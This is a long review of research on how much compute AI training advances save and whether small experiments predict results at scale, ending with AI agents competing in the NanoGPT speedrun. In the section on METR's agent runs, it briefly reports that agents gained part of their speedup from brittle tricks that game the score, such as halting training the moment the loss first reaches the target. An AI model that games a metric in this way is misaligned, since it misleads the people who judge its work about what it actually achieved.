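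Reasoning training can produce very large gains for the compute it uses. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard school mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI argues that using the same extra compute to pretrain GPT-4o for longer would barely have changed its scores. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from about 10% to 71% on AIME 2024.

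*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method that needs very little human input. People write comments on a model's summaries, the model uses the comments to revise the summaries, and it is then trained on the best revisions. With comments on only 100 summaries, GPT-3 learned to write summaries that raters judged to be as good as human-written ones. But in a simpler test, with feedback on which words to remove from a text, only large models could use the feedback.

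A researcher without a large model would therefore have needed more compute to use these methods than the table shows. In most cases the added training took a small fraction of the total compute, but it worked best on a base model that had taken tens or hundreds of times as much. This hardly matters for a laboratory that already has the base model, because it can test many kinds of added training on that same model.

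The training added after pretraining is no longer small in absolute terms. A fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is about 7×10^23 FLOP, roughly twice what it took to train GPT-3. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, far faster than compute for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. If it does, experiments that use a few per cent of a frontier run's compute would be less like the final product.

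### Why there is no gain curve for these methods

For pretraining, researchers can plot an advance's compute-equivalent gain against compute, as they have for the transformer. No one has published a clean curve of this kind for RLHF or reasoning training. Forethought also notes this and gives several reasons why such a curve would be hard to produce.

The results of RLHF and reasoning training depend on all earlier training, including the pretraining data and any intermediate training, so researchers have many more settings to control. Reinforcement learning is probably most valuable when it improves a model on tasks unlike those in its training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. There is also very little public data on how much compute laboratories use after pretraining.

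In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg used public benchmark scores to estimate the gain from reasoning models, measured in pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to scores for a family of ordinary models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, and divided that by the pretraining compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably based on. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the gain was a factor of about 9. Estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

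The calculation is sensitive to the shape of the curve. Take a simple S-curve in which the score s depends on the logarithm of compute, with a slope k for each tenfold increase. The gain is then

10^((ln(s₂/(1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)))/k)

For a rise from 48% to 77%, the two logarithms differ by 1.29. A slope of 1.35 gives a gain of 9, a slope of 1 gives 19, and a slope of 2 gives 4.4. Each family has only a handful of models, so it is difficult to estimate the slope precisely enough to distinguish these values. For very large gains, the implied pretraining run may be impossible because there is not enough text.

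Reasoning models also generate far more text before they answer. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and another 10 to 20 times as many with extended thinking. About half the gain seemed to come from the added training and half from the longer thinking. Measuring the gain only in training compute leaves out the extra compute needed for every answer.

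The choice of test matters at least as much. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, and tests of fiction writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little or none. Judged by raters' preferences, RLHF improved the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model more than a hundredfold increase in compute would have. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the same model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

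More recent data show that progress sped up with reasoning models, but do not show how the gain depends on scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability. On three, reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. The fourth, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers increased both reinforcement learning and the compute used for answering over the same few months, so the trends cannot separate their effects.

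### Would a researcher with only GPT-2 have continued?

OpenAI researchers tried RLHF on GPT-2 and got clear results on style with very little compute. They carried on despite disappointing summaries, and the next year a model trained with RLHF beat one ten times larger, trained without it, at summarising. The smaller model was about the size of the largest GPT-2, though trained on much more text. Someone limited to such models could have built a good summariser and seen that RLHF deserved more work. The suggestion in Epoch AI's newsletter that both RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2 is therefore too strong for RLHF.

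Researchers with only small models would have had much less reason to expect a general assistant. A model that can barely paraphrase a Reddit post gives little sign of how it would handle thousands of different requests. Tests of general ability might have counted against RLHF, and Wei's experiments would have counted against instruction tuning at any size up to 8 billion parameters. A researcher who ranked ideas only by small models' benchmark scores could easily have dropped both.

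The people who developed RLHF had other reasons to continue. Christiano's team wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write as a formula, and Stiennon and colleagues say their work was partly motivated by longer-term concerns about AI systems doing things people do not want. They also worked at a laboratory that was building larger models, so they could expect the base model to improve. An automated researcher would need some similar way to judge whether an idea was held back by a weak model or by a flaw in the idea.

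The newsletter's suggestion is more convincing for reasoning training. GPT-2 would have solved too few multi-step mathematics problems to learn much from its own attempts. A researcher could have chosen very simple puzzles and might have seen some improvement, but that would have been poor evidence that the same method could raise a large model's score on competition problems from 10% to 71%.

Researchers today can download strong open models for free instead of starting with GPT-2, and a laboratory with fixed hardware can keep using the base models it has already trained. Many small experiments on further training that would have failed in 2019 are now informative because the pretraining has already been done. The methods that remain hard to find this way are those that need a more capable base model than any laboratory has yet trained.

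## How reliably do small experiments predict what works at scale?

Every advance covered so far eventually succeeded, so their histories show how good ideas performed on small models, but not how often a promising result on small models fails to hold at scale. A laboratory preparing a large training run has to choose among many candidate changes. Several teams have measured how well small experiments identify the changes that work at scale, usually by training the same alternatives at more than one model size.

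### Forecasting a large run

Developers often train a "ladder" of models that share a design and a dataset, each several times larger than the last. They fit a scaling law to the final losses and use it to predict the loss at their planned compute budget. If the large run's loss is higher than predicted, something has probably gone wrong.

GPT-4 is the best-known example. Shortly after its training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a set of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The forecast was very close, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI warned in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller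 ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In 2024, Meta used runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to forecast how the largest Llama 3 model would score on a set of school science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though that model took nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. In 2026, Videau's team used a formula to forecast loss, with an error of only about 1%.

A 1% error in predicted loss is small enough for planning a run, but too large for choosing between methods. At the 2020 exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute, which is more than many useful methods save. Researchers therefore compare methods side by side, so that shared errors cancel out. Errors are more dangerous when they affect one method more than another, or small models more than large ones, as in the 2020 rule for compute-optimal training.

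### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A badly chosen learning rate can cause both kinds of error. The best learning rate changes as models grow, and searching for it at frontier scale would take too much compute. Maximal update parametrisation (μP), which Greg Yang and colleagues developed from 2020 onwards, is a set of rules for calculating a large model's settings from those that worked best on a small one.

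*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) briefly explains why wider models need a smaller learning rate with the Adam optimiser. A layer multiplies its input, a list of d numbers, by a matrix. When a training step changes the matrix, each output changes by a sum of d products. These products tend to have the same sign, because the step came from similar text, so their sum grows in proportion to d. Adam changes every entry of the matrix by roughly the learning rate η, so each output changes by about η·d. To keep that change the same size in a wider model, η has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 512, a model 16 times wider needs 0.0005.

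A model's random starting weights should instead shrink as 1/√d, because their products partly cancel out and the sum grows only as √d. Each optimiser also needs its own rule for the learning rate. For Muon, a newer optimiser, the learning rate depends only on the ratio of a matrix's two dimensions, so a square matrix can keep the same learning rate at any width.

The rules hold exactly only for infinitely wide networks. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate could still drift at realistic widths, and that rescaling each update to a fixed size reduced the drift. Another approach is to fit a curve to the best settings at several small sizes and extrapolate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) did this for AdamW to predict settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The model's loss came within 0.003 of the best they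 found in a full search at that size.

### Four ways to be wrong

Even with good settings, a small experiment can mislead in several ways:

- A false positive is a change that helps small models but not large ones. Alex Paino of OpenAI said that many innovations turn out this way.
- A false negative is a change that looks useless or harmful on small models but would help large ones.
- A change of rank happens when two options both help, but the better one at small scale is the worse one at large scale.
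- A mismatch of measures happens when a change barely affects the loss but greatly affects what the model can do.

Published studies contain plenty of evidence on three of these. False negatives are much harder to count.

### Changes that worked only for their inventors

Some false positives have little to do with scale. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why so few proposed changes to the transformer had come into general use. They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase at Google, around a baseline model with 223 million parameters. They pretrained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text and tested it on language understanding, summarising and answering questions. They also trained each version separately on translation.

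Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. With a few exceptions, the models took about as much compute to run as the baseline, so these changes failed without any increase in scale. Several of the changes that helped had been invented in the same codebase, which suggests that many published gains depended on details of the inventors' own code. Mistakes in reimplementing the other changes could also explain the failures, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. All six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct.

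Mixture-of-experts, SwiGLU and RMSNorm were among the changes that helped, and many large models now use the latter two. Mixture-of-experts later proved very valuable, and its benefit showed up in this test at a size that was small even in 2021.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) ran a similar test on newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a baseline and 19 modified versions. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 23 billion tokens, which takes about 1.7×10^20 FLOP. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, and its average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

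Six of the 19 changes raised the score by more than twice that amount, six lowered it by more than that, and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 tests and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will appear to work. After correcting for this, the team had only two clear improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm. Softpick makes attention ignore tokens whose weight is below average, and HybridNorm combines two ways of placing normalisation in the network.

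The team then moved up to 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed in all three attempts, each time between training steps 2,800 and 3,500. It normalises signals after the feed-forward layers, a design that researchers already knew could become unstable in deeper networks. One of the two clear improvements therefore failed in a model only two and a half times larger, at least with the settings that all the models shared. Retuning might have prevented the failures.

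The results for the other changes were more encouraging. Seven promising ones finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, including some whose gains at 1.2 billion were within the noise. Two that had clearly hurt the smaller model also hurt the larger one. All seven gains were measured against a single baseline run, so if that run was unlucky, it could have inflated them all. But the smallest gain was 0.9 points, more than four times the random variation at 1.2 billion parameters, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

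The ranking of the seven methods changed a lot. A combination of two changes, QK-Norm and GeGLU, rose from seventh overall to first, while Softpick fell from first to sixth. These shifts could be due to chance, since there were so few methods and mostly single runs. A researcher could use tests like these to discard bad ideas, but not to choose the best of several good ones.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

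The Tencent experiments also include the most striking mismatch between loss and benchmark scores. Sigmoid attention weighs each token independently, whereas standard attention makes the weights add up to 1. The model with sigmoid attention had a loss only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower. With SSMax, another change to attention, the loss was 3.0% higher than the baseline's, but the score was only 6 points lower.

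At an exponent of 0.050, a 2.4% difference in loss is equivalent to losing more than a third of the training compute. But the baseline gained only 1.6 points when it grew from 1.2 billion to 3 billion parameters, so a third less compute would not normally lower the score by anything close to 16 points. A researcher who looked only at loss would also have preferred sigmoid attention to AttnRes, a method whose loss was 13% higher but whose score fell by only 6 points.

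The mismatch seems to mainly affect changes to attention. Zhao and colleagues found that other harmful changes lowered benchmark scores by about as much as expected from their losses, and Wen and colleagues found that when better optimisers improved loss, scores on a common-sense benchmark improved closely in line. The compute-equivalent gains discussed earlier rest mostly on loss, so they are more reliable for optimisers than for new kinds of attention. This error is the easiest of the four to avoid, because running a few benchmarks on a finished model takes little compute.

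### Faster optimisers and weak baselines

Inventors of new optimisers often report that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet until recently almost every large developer kept using AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, then tested only the most promising optimisers on models with 1.2 billion. They trained the models on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. At the smaller sizes, they adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change improved the loss further.

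Much of the gain reported for new optimizers came from comparing them with weak baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

The remaining gain shrank as models grew. The best alternatives, including Muon, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. In the largest of these runs, at about 1.4×10^21 FLOP, AdamW's average benchmark score was slightly higher than Muon's (67.15 against 66.98). Extrapolating from 16 runs, the team predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

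They also found that a test can favour the wrong optimiser even when the model's size stays the same. The loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so a test that stops early may favour one that ends up worse. The ranking also depends on the amount of training text. Muon was best at 20 tokens per parameter, but two other optimisers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at 160.

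Hardware may matter too. A separate study ranked Muon below two improved versions of AdamW. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because the study used one to eight H100s and small batches, and small batches favour methods that average out noise. Someone testing optimisers on a few chips could therefore choose the wrong one for a cluster.

Qiu and colleagues dispute that the gain shrinks with scale. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the scaling rules described above for each optimiser. Muon, Soap and a related optimiser called Shampoo all stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW across this range. When the team did not adjust the learning rate for width, the advantage disappeared quickly as models grew. A gain can therefore seem to fade with scale because the settings are poorly tuned for larger models, much as a fixed training length made mixture-of-experts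 look less useful in larger models.

Wen's team may not have made that mistake, since they fitted a curve for the learning rate and checked its equivalent for AdamW. Their lowest figure also came from models trained on far more text per parameter. Neither study tested models with much more than a billion parameters, so the best evidence about larger models comes from developers who have used Muon.

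### Muon, from speed contests to a trillion parameters

Most of a neural network's parameters are in matrices. Adam scales the update to each entry separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any update matrix can be written as UΣV^T, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ gives how far to move in each. Muon replaces the update with approximately UV^T, which moves equally far in every direction. If the original update would move 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon's moves about 1 unit in each, so the model also learns from the weaker directions instead of mostly from a few strong ones.

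Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) developed Muon in contests to train small models as fast as possible. One used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and the other, the NanoGPT speedrun, used a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2. The table shows the gains different teams reported.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 contest | a small image model | 1.27 over the previous record |
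| NanoGPT speedrun | 124 million | 1.35 |
| Training to the level of the largest GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | about 1.25 |
| Moonshot AI's scaling experiments | 400 million to 1.5 billion | about 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | from about 1.3 down to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |

The first test took almost no compute. The record-setting run used at most 8×10^14 FLOP, in 2.6 seconds on one A100. Training the language model on 10 billion tokens, as the speedrun's original baseline did, takes about 7×10^18 FLOP.

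Moonshot AI then tried the method on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) identifies two changes as crucial: adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusting the size of each matrix's update. With both changes, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot AI used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. The run took about 10^23 FLOP.

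The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 followed later that year. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip, a variant of Muon that limits attention scores. The company had seen these scores grow out of control in a smaller test. The full run took about 3×10^24 FLOP, about 400,000 times as much as the speedrun baseline. According to PyTorch, Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon.

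The speed contests therefore correctly identified a good optimiser, and their estimate of its benefit falls within the range of later estimates. Competition probably helped, because contestants can beat the record with any improvement, including tuning the old optimiser, and this makes the baseline strong. Jordan, quoted by the blogger varunneal, says "I only trust speedruns" and doubts that a good-looking paper shows whether an optimiser works.

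It is less clear how much compute Muon saves at large scale. Three developers, each able to run their own comparisons, chose it for very large models, which is hard to reconcile with Wen's forecast that it would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But they may have chosen it for other reasons, such as saving memory, since Muon stores one running average per parameter and Adam stores two. Measuring the speedup at a trillion parameters would require training a second model of that size with AdamW.

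The contests also could not show how hard Muon would be to run on a cluster. The step that equalises the directions needs a whole matrix at once, but large training runs often split matrices among chips. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that the computation needed for this step rises rapidly with model size. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to favourable circumstances. Moonshot's model had many small experts, so most of its matrices were small. Moonshot already divided the work by placing whole matrices on different chips, and the training software commonly used at the time happened to store data in a way that suited Muon.

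Large experiments can produce false negatives too, and few people will pay to repeat one. For example, a developer with a different design could have tried the original version of Muon on a large model and concluded that it did not work.

### How often does the better dataset stay better?

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) directly estimated how often small experiments pick the right dataset. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections, which included different filters and mixtures of the same sources. They used three random seeds for each combination of size and collection, for 1,050 models in all, and trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter.

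DataDecide ranked 25 collections of training text by the average benchmark scores of 1-billion-parameter models trained on them, and treated that ranking as correct. It then checked, for each of the 300 pairs of collections, whether smaller models picked the same winner. Models with 150 million parameters did so about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, because it has fewer parameters and trains on less text.

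At an 80% hit rate, about 60 of the 300 choices were wrong. Many of those were probably between collections of almost equal quality, where the choice matters little. Chance also affected the ranking treated as correct, because the largest models' scores could vary between seeds by as much as 2 percentage points on most tasks.

Ranking datasets at one model size can't show whether models trained on one dataset improve faster with scale than models trained on another, so the team also tried fitting scaling laws to several sizes. None of the eight methods they tried gave better decisions than the single-size ranking for the same compute. This weakens the case for judging methods by the slopes of their scaling curves. The slopes of the transformer and the LSTM differ enough to see in small runs, but the slopes for most datasets are much closer together, and the extra uncertainty in a fitted curve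 probably cancels out the benefit of estimating the slope.

Changing the measure helped more. Small models rarely answer hard questions correctly, so their scores are mostly noise. But the probability they assign to the correct answer can rise long before they start choosing it. Using this probability, Magnusson and colleagues got more than 80% of decisions right on five benchmarks, including two programming tests, with 0.01% of the target compute. That is about 7×10^16 FLOP, or just over a minute on an H100 at its rated speed. But on two mathematics tests, predictions stayed close to chance with either measure.

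The largest models in this study took about 7×10^20 FLOP to train, about 1/700,000 of Grok 4's training compute. The hit rate could be lower over a longer extrapolation, and the next study describes a case where the better option at small scale becomes the worse one at larger scale.

### When filtering stops helping

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this still helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of increasing size on each version for increasing lengths of time.

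The unfiltered text gave the highest loss of the six versions with little compute, but the lowest with the most compute. This reversal depended on model size as well as training time. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did best on unfiltered text, but a 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of doing so after 100 billion tokens.

A filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a long training run has to repeat many times. Large models also seem able to learn from bad text without much harm. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models' performance.

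This reversal depends on the ratio of compute to text. The team repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, using one filter, RefinedWeb. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimated that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, so filtering should still help today's largest models. This is a bold extrapolation, since the archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample.

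*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes a similar reversal for models trained on captioned images. At the lowest of three compute budgets, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 20 times as much compute, the order was reversed.

Researchers could see both reversals in small runs because they limited the data as well as the compute. An ordinary small experiment has more fresh text than it can use, so it doesn't show the harm from discarding some. To learn how a filter will perform in a large run, researchers have to reproduce the large run's data shortage in the small one.

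### The ideas that left no record

These studies can't include ideas that someone tried on a small model, found useless and dropped, because researchers rarely publish such results. The changes that Narang's and Zhao's teams tested had all worked for their inventors, so the lists contained many possible false positives and few ideas that had failed at the start. Histories of famous advances have the same gap, which is an example of survivorship bias (drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted).

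The transformer and mixture-of-experts worked on small models, but that does not show how many good ideas failed at that scale. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas on small models, and ten of them would help at large scale. Eight of those ten pass the small tests, as do nine of the other 90. The laboratory tries all 17 on larger models and adopts only the eight that help. Every advance it adopted would have looked good at small scale, but that would also be true if only two of the ten good ideas had passed the small tests.

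A few methods may be false negatives, meaning that they failed in small experiments but work at scale. AttnRes and HyperConnections both did badly in the Tencent tests, although Zhao and colleagues say their inventors reported benefits in much larger mixture-of-experts models. Neither is a clear case, because the Tencent version of HyperConnections left out part of the original design, and all the models shared settings that may not have suited these two methods. Instruction tuning in 2021 is a better example. It hurt models with up to 8 billion parameters but helped larger ones, which we know only because the same team tested both.

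Historians could find more evidence by looking for methods that failed in early papers and later succeeded without major changes. As Forethought argues, gains that grow with compute are easier to notice in larger experiments. If small tests had wrongly rejected many ideas with such gains, some should have come back as compute grew. This search would miss ideas that need more compute than anyone has used so far.

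The most direct test would be to choose rejected ideas at random and try them on much larger models. If researchers instead picked the ideas they still believed in, they would mostly be testing their own judgment. If none of 30 randomly chosen ideas helped, a laboratory could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of its rejected ideas would have worked at that scale. Thirty runs of 10^23 FLOP would take less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

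Large laboratories may already have some of this evidence. They test many ideas at several sizes, and their records probably include some that did poorly in small tests but were tried at a larger size anyway. The laboratories could publish how many of these succeeded without revealing any of the methods.

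## What have AI research agents found with cheap experiments?

Laboratories rarely publish their failed experiments, but several groups have now had AI agents do small-scale research from start to finish and released the logs. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. These projects give the best public evidence of what kind of advance researchers can expect when experiments are cheap and nobody has to run them by hand.

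### The experiment loop

Most of the projects use the same loop. A researcher gives the agent a training program, a score to improve and some rules. The agent edits the program, runs a short experiment and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and undoes it if not. Then it tries another edit, and the loop often continues for days.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch, a well-known system for AI research agents, in 2026. *AutoScientists* (2026) uses the same task, in which each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes on one H100, using at most 3×10^17 FLOP. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposes ideas in ordinary language, and an automated system turns them into code and runs them.

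The length of a run determines how much an agent can learn in a given time. The table assumes one machine running 24 hours a day.

| Length of one run | Runs per week | Time to try 100 ideas once | Time to confirm a gain half as large as the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,016 (288 a day) | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 hour | 168 | 4 days | 3 days |
| 1 week | 1 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

The last column matters because two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses. Suppose these losses have standard deviation σ, and the agent runs the old and new versions n times each. The difference between the two average losses then has standard error σ·√(2/n). For a gain of d to be twice the standard error, n has to be 8σ²/d². If d is half of σ, the agent needs 32 runs of each version, or 64 in total. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so looking for small improvements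 is practical only if the runs are short.

Adding machines only partly makes up for slow experiments. A laboratory with 100 machines could run 100 week-long experiments at once, but it would get only one round of results a week. An agent with five-minute runs can use each result to choose the next experiment.

Fast experiments also produce false discoveries quickly. If an agent tries 288 useless edits in a day and keeps every one that passes a test at the 5% level, it will keep about 14. Some of the changes that improved the score in Karpathy's project were just new random seeds, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

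### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, has the longest public record of this kind of search. Contestants start from a language model with 124 million parameters and train it until its loss on a held-out sample of web text falls to 3.28. Every run uses eight H100s, and the fastest wins. Contestants may change the network, the optimiser and the low-level code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

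Much of that gain came from catching up with existing work. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas contributed 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed 1.6. The inventions came mostly in the later records, when there were fewer existing ideas left to borrow.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. The times below come from the list of records in Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

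| AI system | Change | Time before (seconds) | Time after (seconds) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better use of the eight chips, and adjusted connections between layers | 159.4 | 157.5 | 1.2% |
| Locus | A faster program for calculating the loss | 106.9 | 105.9 | 0.9% |
| Aster | Better memory access in low-level code | 92.1 | 91.7 | 0.5% |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and short passages early in training | 91.0 | 89.8 | 1.3% |

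Together these changes cut the time by 3.8%. All contestants cut it by 44% over the same 41 records, so the AI-credited records made up about 7% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a fifth AI-credited record by August 2026.

None of the four is a deep idea, but the same is true of most of the recent records set by people. Four cases are also too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

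There are three reasons to be careful with this evidence. One is that the contest's code and discussions are public, so a model may have seen an improvement during its own training. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents it from copying later records, but it can still use ideas from papers.

The list is also subject to survivorship bias because it contains only successes. The teams behind the four AI records have not said how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how closely people guided the work.

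The last is scale, because a model with 124 million parameters is very different from a frontier mixture-of-experts model. Muon also worked in models thousands of times larger, but a trick that helps only small models would do just as well in the contest.

The record from October 2026 may be an example. Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger reduction than all the other records since January 2025 combined. The method builds a table of which tokens follow which short sequences in 37 billion tokens of training text, and gives the model the most common continuations as hints. This helps most with quotations and stock phrases that the small model has seen too rarely to learn. A large model memorises much more of its training text, so it might gain far less from the hints, but only a test on larger models can show whether it does.

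### What $10,000 of agent time buys

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoided the survivorship problem by running agents itself and counting all of their spending. Six agents started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went to experiments.

The apparent gains from the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR ran the programs again. Of the two newest, Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR estimated from interviews with contestants that each 1% takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. The estimate is very rough, and it leaves out the work of researchers whose papers the contestants drew on.

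The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of the agents' speedup. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training the first time the loss reached the target. An agent given only a score has no reason to prefer improvements that would help other models.

Even so, agents have improved quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even when given hints.

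### Ten thousand runs on one optimiser

The start-up Prime Intellect has run the largest public experiments of this kind. It used a different track of the speedrun, in which the network and data are fixed and agents may change only the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs. These took 14,000 H200-hours, or about ten minutes per run on an eight-GPU machine. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990 at the time.

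The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods that people had already published. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and none of the agents' ideas beat the baseline. The agents also depended on new human records to keep improving. Staff intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check on progress.

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a stricter test. It covered 18 models and 153 runs, the longest lasting almost nine days. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The best human result, still awaiting review, was 2,600 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times and beat the target loss by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The table gives some of the results. Its experiment counts come from Prime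 Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Experiments | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2,920 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 185 | 3,234 | 8% |

The number of experiments explains little of this. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many as Opus 5 and made less progress. Prime Intellect found that the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how well they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. In late tests, Fable 5 also combined pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and one of these pairs saved 31 steps.

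GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, so its results give some idea of how much the agents relied on published human work. It got down to about 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other contestants' code, but only to 3,234 in August, when it could not. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading that code, because the August run lasted about a day, while the May result built on several earlier sessions.

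Fable 5's result is impressive for an agent working alone. It needed 17% fewer steps than the baseline, while the best human entry needed 21% fewer. But Prime Intellect judged that none of the 153 runs had produced a fundamentally new method, since everything that worked resembled something in the literature. Prime Intellect did not test the recipes on larger models, and said it had no strong conviction that methods from such contests would scale.

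Agents have done worse on other tests. Prime Intellect cites a benchmark by the company Intology in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun. The tests differ in track, model and budget, so the share of human progress an agent recovers on one is a poor guide to its share on another.

### Kernels that reached production

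Experiments on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a single operation on a chip, take the least compute. Like FlashAttention, a new kernel usually needs only a quick timing test and a comparison of its outputs with those of a reference implementation.

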